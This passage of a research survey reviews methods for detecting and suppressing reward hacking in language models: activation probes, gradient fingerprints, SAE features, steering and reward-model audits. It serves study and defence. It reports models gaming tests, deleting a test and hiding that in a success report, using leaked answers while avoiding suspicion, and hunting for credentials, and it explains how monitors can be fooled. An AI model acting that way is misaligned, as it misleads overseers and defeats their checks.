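For example, a monitor with two layers might score an answer of three tokens. If the first layer gives the tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its average is 0.6. If the second gives them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its average is 0.7. P(hack) is then 0.65, and the monitor flags the answer.

The monitor's training data came only from the two pure versions, so the mixtures served as a held-out test. The average score rose with the share of hacking data in all three model families, though in Qwen it levelled off at the higher shares. To compare the scores with behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each answer gamed the grading, and computed the monitor's F1 against those judgments. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags):

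F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Hacking data in fine-tuning | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores may overstate how well the monitor works, because F1 depends heavily on how common hacks are. If 82% of a version's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.90. The real monitor scored about the same on Falcon's hack version. The perfect scores for the control versions are also odd, since those versions should have produced few hacks or none. Presumably a monitor also gets credit for agreeing that an answer is honest, in which case it could score well by giving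 the same verdict on nearly all of a version's answers.

Wilhelm and colleagues also had the models reason for about 64 to 512 tokens before answering, and tracked the score as they reasoned. Llama's score started high and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's score rose late in the versions with 5% or 10% hacking data and was steadier in the versions with a larger share. Each family's pattern held at every reasoning length, so an alarm that checked only the first 64 tokens would work much better for Llama than for Qwen.

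Reasoning also raised the score in the 5% and 10% versions of Llama and Falcon, compared with answering directly. The effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen, and absent in the control versions.

### Which model wrote it, or what it wrote

The problem with this experiment is that its training labels record which version of the model wrote each token, not whether the answer was a hack. Every token from the hack version counted as positive, even in honest answers. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost any text, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the effects of fine-tuning on one dataset instead of reward hacking.

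Most of the results fit a score that measures exposure to the School of Reward Hacks dataset about as well as they fit one that measures reward hacking. A score that measured exposure would also rise with the dataset's share of the fine-tuning data. It could also be high from the first few tokens, as it was in Llama, before the model had done any reward hacking.

The comparison with GPT-4o is the best evidence that the monitor detects more than which version of the model wrote an answer, because GPT-4o judged individual answers. But without knowing how many of each version's answers were hacks, it's hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from detecting hacked answers rather than differences between versions. A cleaner test would take one version, say the 50% mixture, and check whether the monitor ranks that version's hacked answers above its honest answers to the same prompts.

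The experiment did not test whether models can hide the signal, since it neither trained them to do so nor rewarded them for it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the signal "unmaskable" in their survey of reward hacking. They also present the rise in the score during longer reasoning as a general effect, although it was weak or reversed in Qwen.

### Labelling what the agent did

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing hacked and honest work from the same model. Qwen3-8B was given competition programming problems to solve. On each turn, it writes a solution and sees the result of a test file that checks the solution on a few examples. It gets at most three turns of up to 600 tokens each. In one setting, it can also rewrite the test file. In the other, the test file is read-only, so the usual hack is a program that recognises the example inputs and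 prints the expected outputs. Twelve hidden tests per problem check whether the program works.

The prompts encouraged hacking. With editable tests, the agent's only goal was to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". With read-only tests, the prompt stated that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Jiang and colleagues define a hack as behavior that departs from the designer's aim of a general solution that passes the hidden tests, even if the prompt allows that behavior. Readers could reasonably question whether an agent with such permission is hacking.

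Without the encouragement, the agent hacked in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs with read-only tests, compared with about 22% before. With editable tests, it hacked in 19.5% of runs without the phrase "by any means necessary" and 16.3% with it, so being able to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than being told to pass by any means. The detectors still achieved AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on the runs with more neutral prompts, although the read-only set contained just 37 hacks.

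The full dataset has 173,561 trajectories, each a record of one run. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of them from the problem, the original and final files, and the test results. An automatic rule labelled the rest honest because they had failed the tests without changing them. A human annotator checked 305 trajectories, using a language model to help read the code, and agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

HackTrace, the detector, reads the agent's activations while it writes its final turn. The main version gives each token i a score

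u(i) = w · normalise([h₁₈(i), h₂₄(i)]) + b

where h₁₈ and h₂₄ are the activations at layers 18 and 24, joined into one long vector. It then averages the eight highest token scores. A hack may take up only one line of a long file, and averaging over every token, as Wilhelm and colleagues did, can drown it out. Suppose five tokens score −2, −1, 3, 5 and −1. Their average is 0.8, but the average of the top two is 4.

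Jiang and colleagues mostly report AUC within each problem, comparing hacked and honest runs on the same problem and averaging over the 239 test problems that had both. None of the test problems appeared in the training data. Pooling runs from different problems can inflate AUC. For example, if an easy problem has one hack in ten runs and a hard problem has nine in ten, a detector that only distinguishes the two problems, and scores all runs on the hard one higher, gets an AUC of 0.90 on the twenty runs together. Within each problem, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score.

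### A failed hack is still a hack

Consider an agent whose program fails two of its five tests. It deletes one of the two and leaves the other. The test file still reports a failure, so the agent gains nothing from the deletion, but it has tampered with the tests all the same. Whether this counts as a hack depends on the label:

| What the agent does | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Label for attempts | Label for successes |
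|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes both failing tests | Pass | Fail | Hack | Hack |
| Deletes one failing test, leaves the other | Fail | Fail | Hack | Not a hack |
| Tries to repair the program but can't | Fail | Fail | Not a hack | Not a hack |
| Repairs the program | Pass | Pass | Not a hack | Not a hack |

Runs like the one in the second row were typical. In the training data with editable tests, the agent attempted 11,003 hacks, and only 294 succeeded. Some failed attempts were crude, such as emptying the test file without writing a solution. A detector trained on the success label therefore receives more than 10,000 examples of tampering marked "not a hack".

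Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors on each of two labels, attempted hacks and successful hacks. Some detectors used activations and others used only the code. The researchers then measured how well each detector ranked attempted hacks above honest work. Detectors trained on attempts had AUCs of 0.946 to 0.998, while those trained on successes had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650. An AUC of 0.133 is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector gave honest work the higher score in about 87% of comparisons.

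One cause is that training on the success label leads a detector to give most tampering a low score. But when Jiang and colleagues removed the failed attempts from the training data, the AUC rose only from 0.435 to 0.509 for HackTrace, and from 0.177 to 0.648 for another activation probe. The detectors also seem to have learned to predict whether a run would pass. With editable tests, honest runs passed more often than hacks did, so a detector that gives passing runs a high score will rank honest runs above hacks. Probes trained only to predict a pass had AUCs of 0.354 and 0.128 for detecting attempted hacks.

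The same two detectors reached 0.941 and 0.990 when trained on 294 attempted hacks from the same problems as the 294 successes, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the result. Detectors that read only the code showed the same reversal, so it isn't specific to activations. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, detectors trained on successes scored 0.45 to 0.70, while those trained on attempts scored at least 0.84.

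With read-only tests, the choice of label mattered much less. Most hacks succeeded (4,385 of 5,466 in the test set), so the labels for attempts and successes usually agreed. Training on successes is therefore risky mainly where hacks often fail. The label for attempts is also the right one for most purposes, since an agent that fails to tamper once may succeed later. Labeling attempts is even more important if the score is used as a penalty in training, as it was in later experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

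### What activations add to reading the code

The labels describe the final files, so a detector could in principle work from the text alone. Jiang and colleagues compared HackTrace with several alternatives. One uses 22 simple features of the files, such as how many test cases the agent removed and whether the expected outputs appear in the program. Another prompts Qwen3-8B with the original test file and the agent's final files and asks whether the submission takes a shortcut. A third, the self-report probe, appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the files, then reads the activations at that point. The table below gives within-problem AUCs, and its next-to-last column gives the share of hacks caught at a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs.

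| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Hacks caught | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during generation | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Simple file features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% | 8.4 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 91% | 30.8 ms |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% | 35.7 ms |

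Activations alone and file features alone have nearly the same AUC, and the gap of 0.002 is within the noise from imperfect labels. But file features do better when the agent edits the tests, while activations do better when it hard-codes the answers. Together they catch 99% of hacks at that threshold, a much bigger improvement than you would expect from the AUCs.

Scoring activations also adds little time to a turn of several hundred tokens, since it took 3.2 milliseconds and generating one token took about 25.5 milliseconds. The self-report probe and the prompted monitor both require running the model again.

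The prompted monitor's score of 0.785 is weak evidence of what a text monitor can achieve, because Qwen3-8B is a small model with no training for this job. It was nearly perfect on hard-coded answers but missed a lot of test tampering. GPT-5.4, a strong model, supplied most of the labels by reading the files and test results, so its verdicts are the main standard for HackTrace. The experiment shows that activations can approximate those verdicts with very little compute, but it can't show that they reveal hacks GPT-5.4 would miss.

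Many of the hacks were also easy to see. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating programs contained a comment naming the shortcut. On Llama-3.1-8B, where nearly all hacks were edits to the tests, the file features alone scored 0.995. Activations alone scored 0.920, and the two combined scored 0.987, slightly worse than the file features alone.

Detection didn't require activations from the original run either. When Jiang and colleagues fed the finished files back through Qwen3-8B and trained a detector on the new activations, the detector scored 0.998, about the same as the combined detector.

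An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, shows that a near-perfect probe can be of little use. The model was trained on arithmetic problems with a grader that had a planted bug. The grader accepted both the right answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced this second number. The experimenter then put it in the prompt as "a previous attempt", added a worked example of copying it and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

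A linear probe on the activations detected these hacks with an AUC of 0.998. But simply comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected them with 100% accuracy. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes the total larger. At the last token of the prompt, where a warning would have been most useful, the probe had an AUC of 0.565, hardly better than guessing.

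The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see by changing the grader to require several lines of working. The model could have gamed this grader by writing fake steps and ending with the copied number, but it never learned to. It did the sums instead, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and this model didn't fake the steps often enough for training to reinforce it. A more capable model might, so the result shows only that a probe adds little while hacks are this easy to see.

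### Warning before the turn ends

Reading the finished files requires finished files, whereas activations are available from the first token. Jiang and colleagues replayed completed runs and applied HackTrace partway through the final turn:

| Share of the final turn written | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
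| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The detector was already fairly accurate halfway through the turn. When the self-report probe was given the same unfinished text, the detector outperformed it by 0.018 at the halfway point and by 0.047 at three quarters.

This doesn't show that HackTrace predicts hacks before they happen, because by the halfway point the agent may already have written the line that reveals the hack. The detector can also draw on earlier turns, in which the agent may have started tampering. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how far ahead of the hack the warning came. They also didn't run the code-based detectors on the same half-written files, which could plausibly have caught some of these hacks just as early.

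An early warning helps little in this set-up, because the agent's code runs only after the turn ends. Checking the finished files before anything runs would also be in time, and stopping early would save at most a few hundred tokens. An early warning would help more with a model that reasons at length before acting, or one whose output the user sees as it is written.

### When the text hides the hack

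Internal signals are most useful when a model uses a shortcut but writes reasoning that looks honest. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) calls this implicit reward hacking. Suppose a maths problem has the answer 6, and the prompt leaks that answer in what looks like a problem ID. The model may write a page of plausible algebra that ends in 6 without mentioning the ID. Comparing the answer with the leak helped in the arithmetic experiment, but it doesn't help here because an honest solution would also end in 6.

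Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied this case in maths and coding tasks. To identify hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted the model's original answer as a hack if the model was right with the correct leak and wrong with the false one. Because this label depends on how the model responds when the leak changes, it can identify hacks that no reader would spot.

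Their detector, GRIFT, uses gradients instead of activations. It works in five steps:

1. Choose the five layers that change the hidden states most.
2. Attach a small set of extra weights to each, and compute how those weights would have to change to make the model more likely to write the same reasoning for the same prompt.
3. Compress this gradient into a short vector, the "fingerprint".
4. Sort the fingerprints of many answers into two clusters, and have a strong language model read 16 examples from the middle of each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.
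5. Score each answer by how close its fingerprint lies to the two cluster centres:

score = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest))

Here each d is a squared distance. A fingerprint with d_hack = 0.5 and d_honest = 1.2 scores 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.30), or about 0.67, so the answer is probably a hack.

On the coding tasks, GRIFT's F1 was around 0.80, compared with about 0.10 for a text monitor (a language model that reads the reasoning) and about 0.60 for TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give a passing answer. On the maths tasks, GRIFT detected hacks early in training, when F1 was at most 0.43 for the text monitor and 0.53 for TRACE. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size.

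These results are better evidence for internal signals than anything in HackTrace, because the labels don't come from the text. The text monitors were open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, though, and a stronger model might have done better. A linear classifier trained on hidden states from the same layers detected some of the maths hacks, but it was worse than GRIFT, which uses gradients, at most points in training. Activation probes are attractive because they need little compute, and GRIFT gives up some of that advantage because it needs a backward pass through part of the model.

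Hidden hacks may also be detectable without access to the model's internals. *Self-Commitment Latency* proposes a variant of TRACE that doesn't require the right answer. It cuts the reasoning off at successive points, makes the model answer at each, and compares those early answers with the model's final one. If a model reasons for 200 words and ends with 6, but already answers 6 after the first ten words, the rest of the reasoning probably did little to produce the answer. This could also happen when a question is easy for the model, so an early commitment justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a hack.

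## What goes on inside a model before and during a reward hack?

As with prompt injection, a signal that predicts a reward hack may play no part in causing it. Suppose a signal rises whenever a task is hard, and models hack hard tasks more often than easy ones. The signal would rise before many hacks, but it would also rise when a model works on a hard task without hacking, and suppressing it might not affect hacking. Researchers test whether a signal causes hacking by changing it and watching what the model does, and they check whether it is specific to hacking by looking for it in runs without a hack.

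### What a model learns before it starts hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests the model's program passed, and the tests had three known flaws. One flaw, for example, let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, measured whether the program worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

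The researchers tracked three abilities: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether flawed tests would accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. They call the combination PRIME, and measured it as follows:

1. Assemble a fixed diagnostic set of problems, each paired with a finished program. Some programs are honest solutions, some are hacks and some are ordinary failures.
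2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), show the model a pair and ask about one of the abilities.
3. Record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers.
4. Let the model answer, and have two other language models score the answer from 0 to 5 for how clearly it shows the ability.
5. At training step 200, compute a concept vector v for each ability, which is the mean activation for answers that scored at least 4 minus the mean for answers that scored at most 1.
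6. Keep v fixed, and compute v·h / ‖v‖ for the activations h from every checkpoint.

The diagnostic set has to stay the same across checkpoints because a model that hacks more also writes more hacked programs. If each checkpoint assessed its own programs, the score might rise only because more of those programs were hacked.

On held-out examples, the three vectors predicted whether an answer would score at least 4 with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The abilities appeared one after another, all of them before hacking became common:

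| Ability | Training step at which it shows in activations | Training step at which it shows in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test result | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking (a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row) began around step 164. Warning signs appeared in the activations only four to seven steps before they appeared in the model's answers, so an operator could get most of the early warning by asking the model questions. The vectors also came from step 200, when the model was already hacking. Someone training a model for the first time would have to use vectors from another run, which might not work on the new one.

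The paper's forecasts of hacking are based on the model's answers rather than its activations. The combined score is the share of hacked programs in the diagnostic set for which the model clearly showed all three abilities. This score helped predict later hacking beyond what current behaviour showed. Among checkpoints that currently hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a low score had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those with a high score.

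The combined score measures what the model can do, which may differ from what it is doing. Around step 180, the researchers copied the model and switched the copy's reward to the complete tests. The copy's hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have kept sounding for a model that had almost stopped hacking. The alarm would have been partly justified, because sustained hacking came back within 22 steps when the flawed tests returned. But a model that was good at reviewing code could also score highly without any tendency to cheat, especially since one of the questions is explicitly about how a program might pass despite failing the task.

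To test whether the concept vectors affect behaviour, Beigi and colleagues removed them from the activations:

h′ = h − α (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

With α = 1, this removes the part of h along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), then v·h = 6 and ‖v‖² = 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

Removing all three vectors lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and adding them raised it. Coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. This is good evidence that the vectors affect hacking, but they also affect other behavior. When they were removed, fewer programs passed the flawed tests and some of the complete ones, and there were more ordinary failures. The vectors seem to help the model write code that will pass a test, whether or not that code is a hack, and the researchers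 don't present removing them as a clean fix.

### Desperation and repeated failure

A model that knows how to cheat may still cheat on one task and not on another, and one possible trigger is repeated failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, tracks "emotion vectors" through long attempts at difficult tasks. Anthropic derives each vector by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel a given emotion. The vector represents the concept of that emotion and doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

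In one case, a user asked the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed, then dropped when the model settled for the trivial case where the free variables are zero. It rose again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. In the end, the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. Anthropic also saw such vectors rise before some reward hacks and had reported similar patterns in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

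The same vector can rise without a hack. In another case, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output in 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early and the "desperate" vector rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds, but the model ended the run by apologizing for being unable to answer. In "answer thrashing", the model means to write one word, writes another and repeatedly fails to correct itself. The "stubborn" and "outraged" vectors rose at the first mistake and returned to normal once the model recovered, and the model did not cheat.

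A high "desperate" reading is therefore better evidence that a task is going badly than that the model is cheating. It is still useful during training, where Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed tasks.

These transcripts show only a correlation, and Anthropic's steering experiments on a different kind of misbehaviour show why the cause is hard to guess. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. The experiments tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview for destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. The negative vectors also made the model deliberate more before acting, which probably gave it more chance to notice the risk. Reward hacking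 may respond differently, but an unpleasant emotion that precedes misbehaviour could be making it less likely.

Individual SAE features can be just as hard to interpret. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Anthropic steered it with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature and adding a moderate amount of it both reduced the search for credentials, but subtracting it made the model continue the task by ordinary means, while adding it made the model refuse. In other settings, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action and only a larger one led to refusal. A strong reading on such a feature could therefore mean that the model is about to either misbehave or refuse.

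### Flagging extreme activations during training

Anthropic also used SAE features to search for problems during training, on a larger scale than before. It chose features that corresponded to concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, using pairs of contrasting examples to find them. The pipeline then worked as follows:

1. Sample transcripts from training at regular intervals.
2. For each feature, find its highest activation anywhere in a transcript.
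3. Flag the transcript if that maximum reaches the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard those in which the feature was active for an innocent reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction.
5. Filter the remaining groups for notable or worrying behaviour, and have people review the most concerning ones.

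A threshold at the 99th percentile produces false alarms by design. Each feature would flag about 1% of transcripts even if they were all as harmless as the calibration set, and 20 independent features would together flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The pipeline relies on later steps to make these false alarms manageable.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria and eventually found them. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another transcript, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active when the model emptied files it was supposed to delete. But the training set-up lacked a deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid solution. The flag was evidence of a faulty task more than of cheating, although Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

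In one transcript from an earlier version of the model, the active features changed as a hack began. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

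Sometimes the readings pointed to reasoning that the model never wrote down. In one run, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. For about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The SAE showed features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts these descriptions because there were so many, but warns that the verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent awareness affected the model's behavior.

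These are selected examples, so they can't show how many hacks the pipeline misses, and they don't explain where the hacking comes from. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before various kinds of misbehaviour and compared how the model continued them before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating at tasks was among the behaviours that increased most. Anthropic had trouble tracing the changes to particular features, but sometimes found training examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

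### Steering a model away from hacks

The most direct causal evidence comes from changing activations while an agent has an opportunity to hack. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench programming tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. A language model labelled sentences in the agent's reasoning as hacking or declining to hack. The researchers computed a direction for each kind of sentence by comparing those sentences with the rest of the same run. They then subtracted the unit-length decline direction from the unit-length hack direction and scaled the result to length 1 to get u.

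They then used u in two ways. One was to shift every reasoning token's activation by the same amount. The other, called activation capping, changes only the tokens that go past a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, u·h − τ) u

With τ = 0, the cap lowers a token's u·h from 3 to 0 but leaves a value of −2 unchanged. A cap suits this signal because the signal tends to spike shortly before a hack, so its maximum over a stretch of text predicts hacks better than its average.

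The researchers also trained "optimised" vectors to make hacking sentences less likely and honest ones more likely. The table shows some of the settings. The last column is for the original versions of the tasks, which can be solved honestly.

| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap along u, τ = −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
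| Cap along u, τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap along u, τ = −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised vector, added (strength 16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, capped (τ = −8) | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The reduction in hacking is large. Effects on honest work are harder to judge because each figure comes from 60 runs (30 tasks, twice each). The 90% interval for the unsteered model's solve rate is 65% to 83%, which includes nearly every other figure in that column. Steering also didn't turn every hack into an honest submission. With the cap at −8, a quarter of the runs ended in neither, compared with 13% without steering.

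It is also unclear how specific u is to hacking. The hack and decline directions partly overlap (cosine similarity 0.35), probably because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the agent acts. To check this, Meek and colleagues used turns that contained neither kind of sentence to build a direction for being close to the next action. This direction had a similarity of 0.63 to the part that the hack and decline directions share. A probe that compared hacking sentences only with ordinary reasoning would therefore partly detect that the agent was about to act.

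Subtracting the decline direction removes the shared part, but steering away from hacking then also pushes the agent towards finishing, because declining to hack usually means submitting a program that fails. Some of the increase in honest submissions may therefore come from the agent giving up sooner. None of the steering settings used a random direction, which would have helped show how much of the effect is specific to u.

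The vectors also affect tasks other than programming. On everyday tasks from School of Reward Hacks, an optimised vector trained with slightly different honest sentences reduced hacking from 42% to 6%, but degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. With a gentler setting, hacking fell to 12% and degenerate answers rose to 6%. The researchers also steered the model along u while it wrote short stories in which honesty would harm the main character's interests. In one, a man has to say whether his stereo broke before he posted it. He lied in 45% of the unsteered stories and in 90% of those written with strong steering towards hacking. The direction seems to include something like dishonesty, which may help it transfer to new kinds of hack but also makes side effects more likely.

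*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) addresses the same problem of generality differently, by deriving directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated from pairs of sentences that aren't about code. It uses 60 pairs for each concept and keeps another 20 for validation. These directions can't depend on programming vocabulary, but they could still miss what is distinctive about hacking a test.

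Written rules worked about as well as most of the steering, and they don't require access to activations. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They showed that adding one sentence, which told the agent to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests, undid most of the rules' benefit. But they didn't test steering against the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't establish that steering is more robust.

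### What the scorer can be fooled by

Many models learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Researchers can examine its activations too, but these show what the reward model tends to overvalue, not what the model being trained is about to do.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what a model's training rewarded when the original reward model isn't available. They collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training on human preferences, then train a new network to pick out the later model's answer from a group. This forces the network to learn what the training rewarded. In five tests, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real reward.

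Next, an SAE breaks the new network's last hidden layer into features. The final score is a weighted sum of that layer's values, so it splits into one contribution per feature:

reward ≈ Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, ωᵢ is the weight the scorer gives it, and c is a constant. If accuracy adds 1.2 to an answer's score and padding adds 0.9, an auditor can see that much of the score comes from padding rather than quality. IR³ marks a feature as suspect if it adds to the reward on known hacks and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

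For a reward that favoured long answers, the method picked out 22 suspect features, in groups such as repetition, needless caveats and list-like padding. Their total contribution detected hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length. Retraining a model with a penalty on suspect features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about as many harmful ones. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks of the kind it is meant to detect, so it is poorly suited to finding unanticipated kinds.

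In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) study reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One such model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The researchers trained SAEs on the reward model's activations and looked for features that differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. To correct a score, they set such a feature to each of its typical values in turn and average the resulting scores, weighted by how common each value is. Suppose a feature is off in 70% of steps and on in 30%, and a step would score 0.5 with it off and 0.9 with it on. The corrected score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, whether the feature is on or off in that step.

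Changing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected normal steps, while changing random features did almost nothing. The effect is therefore causal and fairly specific, but a drop of 0.04 would leave a score like 0.973 very high. When a search procedure used the corrected scores to choose between solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. The features Song and colleagues found therefore explain only a small part of why the scorer overrates wrong steps.

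## Are the monitors detecting attacks or quirks of the test data?

In many benchmarks, the easiest way for a probe to separate attacks from harmless text is to recognise which dataset the text came from. For example, Mosscap is a public collection of attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot, and all of its examples are attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) placed each attempt after the same system prompt, which told the model to protect the password LIGHTHOUSE. A probe trained on some of these examples can therefore catch the rest by recognising the system prompt, even if it has learned nothing about password theft.

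The usual test can't show whether a monitor detects attacks or quirks of the data, because the held-out examples are chosen at random and have the same system prompt as the training examples. Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem in AgentDojo, where position and length alone were nearly enough to detect an injection.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin combined Mosscap with 17 other datasets to get 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. The benign ones include office emails and ordinary questions. The probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, at the last token of the user's message.

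Fomin tested this probe in two ways. Cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Only the second test measures how well the probe works on text from a source that was not in its training data.

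The AUC fell 8.4 points, from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

Part of this drop may come from computing the 0.912 by pooling scores from many separately trained probes, since a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But some failures are clearly in the ranking itself, such as the AUC of only 0.655 within BIPIA, a dataset with instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

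The average also hides large differences between datasets. On Mosscap, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the training data included no other Mosscap examples. On Enron, a collection of ordinary office emails, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% without Enron examples in training. On SafeGuard, accuracy hardly changed. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the differences are approximate. Results also varied by model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the tool-result injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

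Recognising a dataset helps a probe most when all the dataset's examples have the same label. This was true of 11 of the 17 datasets that remained after Fomin merged a small one into Mosscap. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of attacks and benign prompts, so single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained another probe on SAE features. A measure called retention then checks how much each feature's weight depends on any single dataset:

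rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ(without i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.8 without the first, 2.1 without the second and 0.4 without the third. The ratios are 0.9, 1.05 and 0.2. Its retention is the smallest of these, 0.2, because most of the feature's weight came from the third dataset.

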